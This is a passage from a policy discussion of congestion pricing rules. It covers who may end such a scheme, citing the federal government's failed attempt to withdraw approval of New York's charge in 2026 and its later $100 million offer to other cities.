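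The rules should also say who may end the scheme. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval of New York's charge, but a judge ruled against it in March 2026, and it appealed. Yemi reports a legal scholar's view that neither the agreement nor the law behind it lets the government revoke approval at will (*Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke*). In November, with the appeal pending, the government offered $100 million to help other large cities manage traffic, including through their own charges, according to Nessen (2026) in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*. A city that applies could settle in advance what evidence would end its charge and who would decide.
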